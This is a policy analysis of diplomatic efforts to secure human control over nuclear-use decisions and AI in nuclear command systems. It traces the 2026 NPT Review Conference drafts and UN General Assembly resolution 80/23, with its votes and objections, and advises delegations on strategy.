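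The Stockholm Initiative, a group of 16 non-nuclear-weapon states that Sweden brought together in 2019, laid the groundwork on AI. In April 2025 it submitted a paper on emerging technologies to the last Preparatory Committee before the conference. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, describes the paper as the first document devoted to the subject within the NPT. The paper covers disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. In it, the group calls for more awareness, dialogue and transparency, and considers how new technologies could help verify disarmament.

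According to South Korea's statement to the committee, the paper also contained the Seoul summit's clause on "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which 63 states had accepted. South Korea wanted the 2026 conference to call on all nuclear-weapon states to endorse and implement the clause. Its supporters had therefore proposed one of the strongest available wordings a year before the conference.

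Other delegations at the 2025 session asked for much the same thing in different words. The African Group wanted "full and meaningful" human control, while Indonesia preferred "meaningful and effective". Brazil warned that AI in nuclear command could destabilise relations and encourage states to expand their arsenals. The Holy See was more concerned about cyberattacks on early-warning systems. Alvira considers these discussions superficial, and blames a crowded agenda and the nuclear-weapon states' reluctance to talk about their command systems. The differences in wording probably also made it harder for a chair to find a single sentence to adopt.

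The last Preparatory Committee before a Review Conference is supposed to send it recommendations. In May 2025 the committee agreed on the dates, venue, president and a procedural report, but not on any recommendations. The year before, the chair's summary was kept only as a working paper. Russia insisted on a footnote saying that the summary was not a consensus document, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a newsletter from a disarmament campaign. The committee therefore sent no agreed wording on human control to New York. In 2026 the Stockholm Initiative submitted another paper on emerging technologies, and the International Committee of the Red Cross submitted one on reducing nuclear risks.

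### The general debate and the president's first draft

The conference opened on 27 April 2026 with three days of general debate. Reaching Critical Will lists 19 governments, the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries) as worried about the risks from new technologies. The list includes Viet Nam, the conference president's country, but none of the nuclear-weapon states, and Portugal is the only NATO member on it.

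Mexico, Sri Lanka and Guyana asked for human control in their national statements. The African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement called for "full and effective" human control until nuclear weapons are eliminated, and the Arab Group made a similar demand. The members of the nuclear ban treaty went further and asked for control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, as in resolution 80/23. Together these groups speak for most of the NPT's parties. But they also press the nuclear-weapon states on almost every other subject, so human control could easily look like one more complaint on a long list.

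The conference president, Ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a 13-page "zero draft" for comment on 6 May, in the second week, before the main committees had reported. Main Committee I had begun meeting only the Thursday before. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy 2026) notes that a comparable draft came in the final week in 2022.

This gave delegations two more weeks to negotiate. It also meant that Viet's team had probably settled much of the wording before the committee had done much work. A delegation that first proposes its sentence in Main Committee I may now be commenting on an existing text. It would do better to take the sentence to the president-designate during the consultations before the conference.

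### How the paragraph changed

The wording in the table comes mainly from two anonymous and unverified comparisons of the drafts, both titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*. One compares the zero draft with the first revision (Rev.1), and the other compares Rev.1 with Rev.2. Accounts by the Arms Control Association, the United Nations and Elbahtimy confirm several of the main phrases. Delegations should check the rest against the official drafts (UN document symbol NPT/CONF.2026/CRP.2) before quoting it.

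| Draft | On human control | On emerging technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May, paragraph 61 | "effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | Seeks measures against risks such as interference in command and control; AI not named |
| Rev.1, 13 May, paragraph 60 | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons"; welcomes the nuclear-weapon states' own statements | Same, with AI named |
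| Rev.2, 17 May, paragraph 59 | Same, but now "full and effective" | Names AI, drops the examples of risks and adds the benefits of new technologies |
| Rev.3, 21 May | Nothing | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Rev.4, 22 May | Nothing | Same phrase as Rev.3 |

The zero draft's reference to control "over nuclear weapons at all times" can reasonably cover an uncrewed carrier that chooses its own target, but the sentence did not specify who had to maintain this control. Many delegations supported the sentence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), while several thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command. Several also wanted it to require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure effective human control of decisions on nuclear use.

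Rev.1 met this request only in part. It referred to decisions but did not require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure anything. This narrowed the commitment, because wording about decisions does not clearly rule out automatic launch. Delegations trying to strengthen the paragraph may have helped weaken it, though the new wording also resembled what China and the United States had accepted in 2024 and may have been meant for them. The explicit mention of AI was a clearer gain, which the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026) attributes to the states that had pressed for stronger language.

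By Rev.2 the sentence combined phrases from both sides. "Full and effective" was the Non-Aligned Movement's wording, and "human control and involvement" came from the 2022 paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Rev.2 omitted the part of that paper that extended control to informing and executing a decision. It also dropped the mention of interference in command and control, which had been the paragraph's only reference to the systems on which a leader depends.

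All three versions also called for "transparent and evidence-based discussions among States parties", but this was dropped with the rest of the paragraph. It may have been the most useful part in practice, since the nuclear-weapon states have never had to explain to the other parties what they mean by human control.

Delegations also lost a passage on risk reduction. Up to Rev.2, the suggested measures included lower alert levels and procedures that give leaders more time to decide. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that in Rev.3 the nuclear-weapon states only had to "explore voluntary measures" and the reference to alert levels was gone. Neither this account of Rev.3 nor the United Nations' summary of Rev.4 mentions more time for decisions. The lost measures would probably have done more than the sentence on human control to reduce the danger that a leader acts too quickly on a false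 alarm.

### How delegations edit a draft

From 18 May the full conference went through Rev.2 paragraph by paragraph. Nobody had nominated a chair for the Drafting Committee, so Viet did not convene it and led the reading himself, according to an automatic transcript by the United Nations (2026). Countries had five minutes per intervention and groups had eight, after which the microphone switched off. Viet asked for concrete changes and for reactions to other delegations' proposals. Rev.2 had come out only the evening before, and China's representative was still waiting for instructions from Beijing.

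The session that afternoon, transcribed in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), shows that delegations give weight to language from earlier agreements. Australia, Japan and others wanted to add a condition to a paragraph on the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, replied that the paragraph repeated Article IV of the treaty, and Brazil and the Philippines defended it for the same reason. Japan asked to restore an earlier sentence on safeguards because it matched the final document of 2000.

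Delegations could not defend the paragraph on human control in this way. No earlier Review Conference had agreed on such a sentence, and four nuclear-weapon states (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) had voted against the General Assembly resolution that contained one, though it passed. Supporters of the paragraph could quote national statements, but these are worded differently and bind only the governments that made them.

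### Russia's objection

*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and Cambodia among the paragraph's supporters. South Korea and Switzerland belong to neither the Non-Aligned Movement nor the nuclear ban treaty, so support went beyond the groups that had asked for human control in the general debate. Russia objected that the language was unnecessary. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), writes in InDepthNews (2026) that Russia alone opposed the text on AI.

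Russia's objection probably led to the deletion, but nobody involved has publicly confirmed this. Viet made many other cuts at the same time, going from 93 operative and 19 preambular paragraphs in Rev.2 to 45 and 7 in Rev.3. Some of these cuts helped other governments. Elbahtimy notes that removing all mention of New START, the expired treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, avoided a dispute with Washington. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove more specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. When a president is trying to halve a text in three days, even a weak objection from one state may be enough to remove a paragraph.

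The objection that a sentence on human control was unnecessary because states already complied was weak, since diplomats routinely repeat such sentences. In January 2022 the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Viet kept that statement, and in Rev.3 he moved it from the preamble to the first operative paragraph. If repetition was acceptable there, it was hardly a reason to exclude human control. Russia may have been more concerned that other parties could ask at every later meeting how it was carrying out an agreed sentence.

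### Why nobody called a vote

In theory the supporters could have outvoted Russia under Rule 28, which allows a two-thirds vote after a 48-hour delay. With 130 states attending, 87 votes would have been enough even if every state had voted. Resolution 80/23 had received 118 votes in the General Assembly five months earlier, so a paragraph on human control might well have passed.

The parties do not use the voting rule for questions of substance. In 1995 a simple majority could have decided the indefinite extension of the treaty, and more than 100 governments sponsored it, but the parties still adopted it without a vote. A promise that Russia had voted against would have been worth little. Every group also risks losing votes on other issues. NATO members could lose one on the American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, and Iran could lose one on its nuclear programme.

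On the first day of the 2026 conference, the United States objected to Iran's election as one of the vice-presidents, and Reaching Critical Will reports that it apparently wanted to demand a vote. Other governments talked it out of this because a vote could have derailed the conference at the start. The United States and several allies instead "disassociated" themselves from the election, which put their objection on record without blocking it.

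There was also too little time for a vote on human control after the paragraph was dropped from the text on Thursday 21 May. The conference was due to end on Friday, and a vote requested on Thursday could not have taken place before Saturday. Supporters would have had to request one earlier, while the paragraph was still in the text and they had no reason to. A vote would also have added little to what the General Assembly vote had already shown.

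### The dispute over Iran

The conference failed because of a separate dispute over Iran. Paragraph 15 of the final draft contained the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected to the removal of an earlier passage on the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward, so no state formally blocked it.

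He named the Iran paragraph as "a very important reason" for the failure but also spoke of difficulties in other sections. Sethi and Samudra write that people "quickly pinned" the failure on this one paragraph. In the last round Viet had also removed the paragraphs on North Korea and on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, apparently because Russia objected. Japan, South Korea and some European governments were very unhappy about this. Nobody knows whether any of them would have objected to the whole document, because he never asked for its adoption. The United States said it had been ready to join a consensus on Rev.4.

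The proposal on human control therefore did not fail because of Iran. If Washington and Tehran had settled their dispute, the parties would probably have adopted a document that left out human control. According to the United Nations, the closest Rev.4 came was a phrase about discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, in a list of measures to reduce strategic risks. A compromise on human control would also not have saved the document.

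Supporters of human control may even have been better off without Rev.4. If the parties had adopted it, its phrase about risks and benefits would have become the agreed NPT language on the subject, and the nuclear-weapon states could have cited it in 2031 to resist anything stronger. Delegations can also still use drafts that the parties never adopted. During the 2026 negotiations, some delegations cited the failed 2022 document's more detailed text on protecting nuclear facilities. A working paper in 2028 can likewise start from paragraph 59 of Rev.2.

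### What might have saved the paragraph

The most promising approach would have been to use the phrase "decisive human involvement and judgment" from Russia's national report for the conference, which was public by April, before the zero draft. Supporters could have proposed that "the nuclear-weapon States will maintain decisive human involvement and judgement in any decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia could still have called this unnecessary, but it would have had to explain why it objected to wording from its own report.

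Russia's phrase does not clearly forbid automatic launch, so this approach would have given delegations that had found the zero draft too weak something weaker still. But it would have been the first sentence on human control that all five nuclear-weapon states had agreed to in the NPT, and later conferences could have built on it. Since agreed language counts for so much in these negotiations, the weaker text would probably have been worth accepting.

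Delegations had a smaller option on the last day. Rev.3 still listed discussions on emerging technologies among the possible measures. Adding the words "including human control over decisions on nuclear use" would have put the subject on the agenda of those discussions without committing anyone to a particular answer. Viet had urged delegations not to reopen the text, but he remained available for private talks and changed other passages overnight.

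The United States tried to remove text supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and failed, which Flatoff and Kimball attribute to the efforts of the vast majority of states. Those states had advantages that the supporters of human control lacked. Earlier Review Conferences had agreed on the test ban, 178 NPT parties had ratified the treaty, and 38 states had issued a joint statement during the conference. The published accounts mention no comparable joint statement on human control. The two cases also differ because the United States accepted the result, and Russia might not have accepted a similar defeat.

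Viet could also have recorded human control as a view that many parties held. The review section of the 2010 document recorded views this way, under the president's own responsibility. But Viet gave Rev.3 a different form, with a list of actions on which "States parties decide", and this left little room for anything they had not agreed on. A delegation that sees a draft changing in this way should rewrite its sentence at once to fit the new form.

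### Starting with safeguards

Alvira proposes that the parties begin with less sensitive uses of AI. Her main example is safeguards, the IAEA inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Software could help inspectors sort through camera footage from nuclear plants. She argues that this kind of technical cooperation could help advance a process in which almost everything else is in dispute, and prepare for a wider discussion of AI if the political will develops. The European Leadership Network (2026) similarly placed an essay on emerging technologies and the NPT in the peaceful uses section of its collection.

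Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Alvira quotes, has warned that raising AI in official nuclear talks could undermine the consensus on reducing nuclear risks at a time when it is badly needed. Alvira takes the warning seriously but replies that the NPT would fall behind the technology if its parties left AI aside for the sake of agreement. Her proposal would respond to Rand's worry by getting the parties used to discussing AI together, and the IAEA has inspectors and engineers who can explain what the software does.

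The events of 2026 weaken the case for it. The conference broke down over a country whose safeguards record was in dispute, although safeguards were supposed to be the uncontroversial subject. Even a general sentence in the zero draft about regularly assessing safeguards in the light of technological developments seems to have been dropped from Rev.1. Governments that distrust the IAEA's findings on Iran are unlikely to see software that helps produce such findings as a neutral topic.

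Safeguards also fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. If the parties started there, they would first examine how AI could monitor those states, while the nuclear-weapon states avoided discussing their own use of AI. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement would probably see this as a familiar imbalance. Experience with camera footage would not help much with nuclear command, where errors are far more dangerous and there is almost no time to check them.

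The greatest risk is that an easier subject replaces human control. Something like this happened to the 2026 drafts. Rev.2 introduced the benefits of new technologies next to human control, and Rev.3 and Rev.4 kept the benefits but dropped human control. A delegation can support work on AI in safeguards for its own sake, but it should keep that work in a separate paragraph, under Article III, so that nobody can offer it as a substitute for human control.

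### From the Preparatory Committee of 2028 to the conference of 2031

The parties have agreed to hold the next Preparatory Committee in 2028 and the next Review Conference in New York in 2031. If the usual pattern holds, the committee would also meet in 2029 and 2030. The schedule is less certain than it looks, because the American representative told the closing meeting in 2026 that the parties might have seen the end of Review Conferences' relevance. These meetings are still the only ones at which all five nuclear-weapon states have to listen to the other parties on this subject.

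Before 2028, a delegation should settle on one sentence and find sponsors from different political groups. The Stockholm Initiative is a good place to start because its members include Indonesia, South Korea and Switzerland, all of which backed the language in 2026. It would help to add an African member of the Non-Aligned Movement and a NATO country. The delegation should also talk privately with Russia during this period to learn whether it objects to the principle, to particular words or only to having them in an NPT document, since each objection calls for a different answer.

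At the 2028 session the sponsors can submit a short working paper with the sentence written as a paragraph of an outcome document. They can ask each nuclear-weapon state to explain its pledge and record the answers, because a government's exact words are the best material for a later compromise. They should also ask the chair to include the paragraph in the summary. The summary may again have no agreed status, but later delegations can cite it.

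The sponsors should use the 2029 session to adjust the wording in response to objections. In 2030 the committee has to try to agree on recommendations and will probably also choose the president of the conference. The sponsors should press for a recommendation on human control but not rely on it, since the committee adopted none in 2025. The months between the president's selection and the conference probably matter more, because if the next president follows Viet's example and circulates a draft in the second week, much of the text will come out of consultations held in those months.

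The nuclear-weapon states tend to publish their national reports shortly before the conference. Someone in the delegation should read them as they come out and compare them with the proposed sentence, so that any usable phrase is ready before the first draft.

In the 2031 general debate, the sponsors can read out a joint statement with as many signatories as possible, as the supporters of the test ban did. In the main committee, they should all defend the same sentence and not add demands that would give an objector more to attack. Once the revisions start, a few people need authority to accept changes without waiting for their capitals, because a new draft may come out in the evening and be discussed the next morning.

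The delegation should have its fallback wording ready by the start of the last week and show it to the president before he starts to shorten the text. If the paragraph is cut anyway, the delegation can ask for a few words in whatever list remains. It can also read the lost sentence into the record in its closing statement and name the governments that supported it.

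## Passing a General Assembly resolution: the case of resolution 80/23

A single government can block a sentence in an NPT outcome document, but not a General Assembly resolution that most states support. Mexico relied on this in 2025 when it asked the Assembly to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. Resolution 80/23 passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states, which would have to meet the demand, voted against it, so its sponsors have to find other uses for the result.

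### From draft to resolution

Any UN member can submit a draft to the First Committee. Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta had joined Mexico as main sponsors by the time the draft came out on 16 October. The UN General Assembly's library record lists ten more sponsors: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland.

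Sponsoring a draft is an easy way to show support, and governments can sign up until just before the vote. This draft had a narrow group of 16 sponsors. None of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO, and all six main sponsors are parties to the nuclear ban treaty. A government that dislikes the ban treaty could easily see the draft as part of the same campaign. A sponsor such as South Korea, which had hosted the 2024 summit on military AI, would have made the draft harder to see that way.

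The committee groups its drafts by subject and votes on them at the end of its session. Mexico's draft, known as L.56, belonged to the group on nuclear weapons. The chair explained the procedure on 30 October, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025):

1. Sponsors introduce their drafts in statements of up to five minutes.
2. Delegations that wish to do so explain how they will vote, in a single statement that covers every draft in the group.
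3. The committee votes on the drafts one after another, and nobody may interrupt except on a point of order about the voting.
4. Delegations that preferred to wait explain their votes afterwards.

If nobody asks for a vote, the chair declares the draft adopted. In 2025 delegations asked for votes on 49 of the 63 texts. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States requested the vote on L.56, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). A delegation can also request a separate vote on one paragraph, so a government can support a text while recording its doubts about part of it. The committee voted separately on two paragraphs of L.56.

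Sponsors of a draft resolution may not explain their votes on it. Mexico therefore had to make its case on 30 October before Russia had stated its objections, and it pointed out that the draft created no new process and cost the UN nothing. Any answer to the objections had to come from supporters who were not sponsors, so a friendly government that wants to explain its vote may do more good by not sponsoring the draft. The rule is loosely applied, however. At the same meeting, Cuba explained its vote on a draft about the ban treaty after saying it was a sponsor.

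The committee adopted L.56 on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Its report then went to the full Assembly, which voted on more than 60 disarmament texts on the morning of 1 December. The same states vote both times, so results rarely change much. L.56 gained three votes in favour and one more against, cast by the Central African Republic, and became resolution 80/23.

### What the resolution asks for

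The text has nine preambular paragraphs, which give reasons, and four operative paragraphs, which contain the requests. The first three preambular paragraphs put the subject in the context of disarmament, describing the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use and the reduction of nuclear risks as urgent but no substitute for disarmament. The next three say that AI could shorten the time leaders have to respond and distort the information they act on, and that the software could malfunction, be hacked or produce false results. Two more quote the pledges of human control by China and the United States and by France and the United Kingdom. The last says AI could also help verify disarmament.

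Operative paragraph 1 demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. Paragraph 2 urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish and implement policies to that effect. It also asks them to "voluntarily inform relevant forums" about how they do so, "without prejudice to national security". These two qualifications let a government say almost nothing, but other delegations can still use the request to raise the question at every NPT meeting. The published pledges mostly state the principle without explaining how it is carried out.

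Paragraph 2 is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States". India and North Korea are not nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, but both called themselves that in the same round of debates, so they would find it awkward to argue that the paragraph does not apply to them.

Paragraph 3 stresses the need for "common understandings, confidence-building measures and other appropriate measures" on human control. It names the disarmament bodies, regional forums and meetings of parties to relevant treaties as places to develop them. The NPT is the obvious treaty, and its 2026 conference was the first chance to act on the paragraph. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprinted all the operative paragraphs, so delegates had the text to hand. But under paragraph 3, each forum is to act only within its existing mandate, so none of them has a new task or a deadline.

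Paragraph 4 put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in the autumn of 2026. The resolution does not provide for a meeting, a report or an expert group. By contrast, the resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted on the same day led to the exchange in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare describes as the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices.

UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records the explanations given after the vote. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon states had still declined to support it. Switzerland praised the same changes and said they had contributed to its vote in favour. Mexico's concessions therefore seem to have won over some middle-ground governments but none of the five nuclear-weapon states.

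### Legal weight

The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to make recommendations to states on disarmament, but not to give them orders. The Assembly can make binding decisions on its own internal matters, such as its budget and agenda. Paragraph 4, which added an item to the agenda, is therefore the only part of resolution 80/23 with a direct legal effect.

Assembly resolutions can also help to create customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states follow them in practice and believe that the law requires it. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that resolutions can be evidence of such a rule, depending on their content and the circumstances of their adoption. It found that a long series of Assembly resolutions calling the use of nuclear weapons illegal did not establish one, because many states had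 voted against them or abstained.

Resolution 80/23 would probably fail the same test. Fifty-three states opposed it or abstained, including most nuclear-armed states, whose practice would count most. Human control has one advantage over the rule the court considered, because several of the opponents say they already follow it. But they describe it as a policy or a commitment rather than a legal obligation, and a customary rule exists only if states believe the law requires them to follow it.

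In a joint statement delivered by France on 31 October, the British, French and American governments denied that the ban treaty contributes to customary law in any way. The statement, published as France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), contains no such denial about human control. The omission is weak support for a legal argument, since nobody had claimed that L.56 stated existing law, but the three governments have not ruled the argument out.

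The explanations of vote may be the resolution's most useful result. In the same joint statement, the three governments repeated their commitment to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration thus endorsed wording from the Biden years. On 3 November, India told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, almost four months before its foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament the same. The resolution prompted all four of these nuclear-armed states to put a pledge on record, although none of them voted for it.

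### What the numbers mean

Governments and campaigners can describe the result of 1 December in several ways, depending on whom they count.

| Votes in favour as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| votes for and against | 118 of 127 | 93% |
| all states that took part | 118 of 171 | 69% |
| all UN members | 118 of 193 | 61% |

The Assembly uses the first figure, because its rules do not count abstentions as votes. Even the two-thirds majority that the Charter requires on important questions would have needed only 85 of the 127 votes cast. It is hard to tell why 22 members did not vote. A small mission may have had nobody in the room, and a state far behind with its UN dues can lose its vote. If supporters quote 93%, someone will probably reply that a quarter of the states taking part abstained.

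Comparing resolution 80/23 with other texts the Assembly voted on that morning is more informative than a percentage. The figures come from Reaching Critical Will's list.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/23 on AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| India's text on reducing nuclear danger | 117 | 50 | 11 |
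| Japan's text on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons | 147 | 5 | 26 |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |

The resolution on human control won nearly the same number of votes as the one on the ban treaty but met far less opposition. Most governments that vote against the ban treaty did not vote against the human control resolution. Japan, for example, voted no on the ban treaty text and abstained on the human control text, L.56. India's text, which calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert, drew 50 votes against. Allies of the United States evidently find a demand for human control easier to accept than a demand to lower the weapons' readiness.

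If all 44 abstaining states had voted yes, resolution 80/23 would have had 162 yes votes, close to the total for the text on military AI. Abstentions, rather than opposition, held down the yes vote, so a sponsor who wants a better result should study the governments that abstained.

The votes on single paragraphs help to identify governments' doubts. The paragraph on AI's technical limitations received the least support in the committee, with 94 votes in favour, 8 against and 47 abstentions. Its support rose to 104 in the Assembly, but nine more states took part in that vote, so the increase is weak evidence that any state changed its position. The paragraph that put the subject on the 2026 agenda received 104 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, so some governments were evidently unwilling even to schedule another discussion.

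### How the nuclear-armed states and American allies voted

The list of opponents comes from the United Nations' account of the Assembly meeting, and the positions come mainly from the explanations of vote.

| State | Vote | Position |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text says too little about the benefits of AI; they already keep human control |
| Russia | Against | Premature, and mainly a matter for states with nuclear weapons |
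| Israel, North Korea | Against | No explanation of vote on this text |
| China | Abstained | Affirmed human control over nuclear decisions with the United States in 2024 |
| India | Abstained | Humans decide on nuclear use, but the subject needs more discussion |
| Pakistan | Not against | Supported human control in its 2025 paper to the UN |
| Japan | Abstained | An important subject, but risks and opportunities need a better balance |
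| Australia | For | Ensuring human control matters, but the text could say more about opportunities |
| New Zealand | For | Welcomed the new resolution |

The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, none of which explained its vote. Neither South Korea nor any of NATO's other 29 members voted against the text. The UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows how each country voted in the committee, and a delegation should check the votes of Pakistan and the individual NATO members before approaching them.

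Russia was isolated too. Kazakhstan, which belongs to a military alliance with Russia, was a main sponsor. Belarus, Russia's closest ally, voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons that day but not against this one. Neither the United States nor Russia managed to persuade its allies to oppose human control, although Russia openly asked other delegations to vote no.

### The objections and the answers to them

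The most common complaint was that the text neglects the potential benefits of AI. This was the only reason France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave for not supporting the resolution. Japan abstained over the text's balance between risks and opportunities. India also wanted recognition that AI could have "positive effects" on nuclear command, and warned against stigmatising a whole technology. Australia shared the concern but still voted in favour.

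The resolution does not ban AI from command systems, and its preamble already mentions AI's possible benefits for verification, transparency and accountability in disarmament. It leaves out better warning and fewer mistakes in a crisis, which these governments care about more. The sponsors could add this in a single sentence, but they should keep it in the preamble so that it cannot displace the language on human control, as similar text did in the 2026 NPT drafts.

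The British, French and American governments also implied that the resolution was unnecessary because they already have a policy of human control. This is a poor reason to vote against it, because a government that keeps human control loses nothing by supporting a demand for it, and national policies can change with the next election. The three governments have a stronger case for objecting to paragraph 1, which is broader than what they have promised. They did not say whether this was a reason for their vote, and Mexico could ask them.

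Russia again objected to undefined terms and said that any declaration without agreed terms would be "speculative". India made the point more mildly, referring to concepts without a common understanding. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not take account of what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons.

The supporters' statements are good evidence for this objection. Australia read the resolution as a signal about control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, Zimbabwe as a demand for "total and uncompromised" control of the weapons, and Iran as support for "meaningful human control", a phrase the text does not contain. Paragraph 3 partly answers the objection by calling for common understandings. But the resolution demands control first and leaves its meaning for later, so the objection remains strong unless a new version names the act that a person must perform.

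Russia also called it counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from the wider question of strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. In its view, the discussion belongs mainly among the states that have the weapons. Russia's voting record weakens this argument, because on the same day it opposed the general text on military AI, which does not single out nuclear weapons. The resolution also doesn't prevent the nuclear-armed states from talking among themselves, and a nuclear war would harm countries that would not take part in those talks.

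Russia is nevertheless right that only the states with nuclear weapons can change how those weapons are launched. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Australia made a similar point politely when it encouraged Mexico to keep engaging the nuclear-weapon states. Rewording the resolution cannot remove this objection, because it is about which states did not vote in favour.

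An American objection often linked to resolution 80/23 was about the other text on military AI. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States said that text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The association considers the American vote on resolution 80/23 consistent with the same outlook, which is plausible. The objection is weak as a criticism of resolution 80/23, which creates no institution and covers only nuclear command. It is more understandable as a worry about later steps, since paragraph 3 calls for unspecified "other appropriate measures". A new version could state that it concerns only nuclear weapons and does not seek to regulate AI in general.

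Switzerland abstained on the preamble's paragraph about technical limitations because "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" can affect any digital system, not only AI. It also thought the paragraph might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt and Zimbabwe made the opposite complaint, that the title called the risks "possible" when they were real. Listing only problems typical of AI, such as confident false outputs and the difficulty of explaining them, would easily meet Switzerland's first objection and might win over some of the 47 states that abstained on the paragraph.

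### Does a rule on human control make nuclear weapons acceptable?

Some supporters of disarmament worry instead that if the Assembly demands that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons, it may seem to accept that people can rightly do so. Zimbabwe (2025) explained its vote partly to prevent this reading, and wrote that its support was not a "license for any use or threat of use" of the weapons. Iran, which also voted in favour, said that reducing risks could not replace genuine disarmament.

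Diplomats take such implications seriously. In the same debates, New Zealand objected to the phrase "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" in Japan's resolution because it implied that nuclear rhetoric could be responsible. Nuclear-weapon states also appear to use human control to present themselves as responsible owners. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised such control in their 2022 paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*.

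The preamble of resolution 80/23 and the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" protect against this reading about as well as a text can. New Zealand welcomed the resolution and voted for it despite its sensitivity to such implications. The main sponsors had all joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and in December 2026 the treaty's parties also called for human control. The states most committed to abolition have evidently decided that the rule is worth having even if it might be read this way.

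The concern that work on AI distracts from disarmament is harder to dismiss when it comes to diplomats' time, because a small mission that spends the autumn on AI has less time for disarmament. A government that has promised human control can also point to that promise when others ask about nuclear reductions. Sponsors can limit the damage by keeping words such as "responsible" out of the text and by raising human control alongside other demands, not instead of them, but they cannot control how a nuclear-armed state uses the promise at home.

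### The 2026 session

Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026. Press accounts of the First Committee's work that autumn mention no new draft or vote under this item. The News India Times report on India's speech of 19 October does not mention a text. The committee was voting on nuclear drafts by 27 October, when it adopted Japan's annual resolution by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

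This is weak evidence that nothing happened, because journalists cover only a few of the committee's sixty or so texts. The reliable source is the Secretariat's list of proposals and votes, which in 2025 appeared on 18 November. A delegation should check the 2026 list before claiming that the Assembly renewed the resolution or that the sponsors dropped it.

If there was no new text, resolution 80/23 still stands, because Assembly resolutions do not expire. The agenda item might lapse, but this would matter little because a draft does not need its own item. Mexico submitted the 2025 draft under the general heading "General and complete disarmament", and any government could do the same in October 2027.

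A less ambitious option is to ask the Assembly only to keep the subject on its agenda. In 2025, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands did this for the stalled treaty on material for nuclear weapons, replacing their usual resolution with a short decision that passed by 166 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions. Iran voted against it and complained about the weaker format. A similar decision on human control would probably win many more than 118 votes, because it would contain hardly anything to oppose, but it would add nothing to the existing text.

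A full second resolution makes sense only if it gains support, since opponents could present a lower vote total as a loss of interest. Consultations can move votes. In September 2025, Japan met the Arab Group in Geneva and strengthened a paragraph on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and the group went from abstaining on that paragraph to supporting it. But Egypt, a leading member, still abstained on the resolution as a whole. Such changes win over governments that object to a particular sentence.

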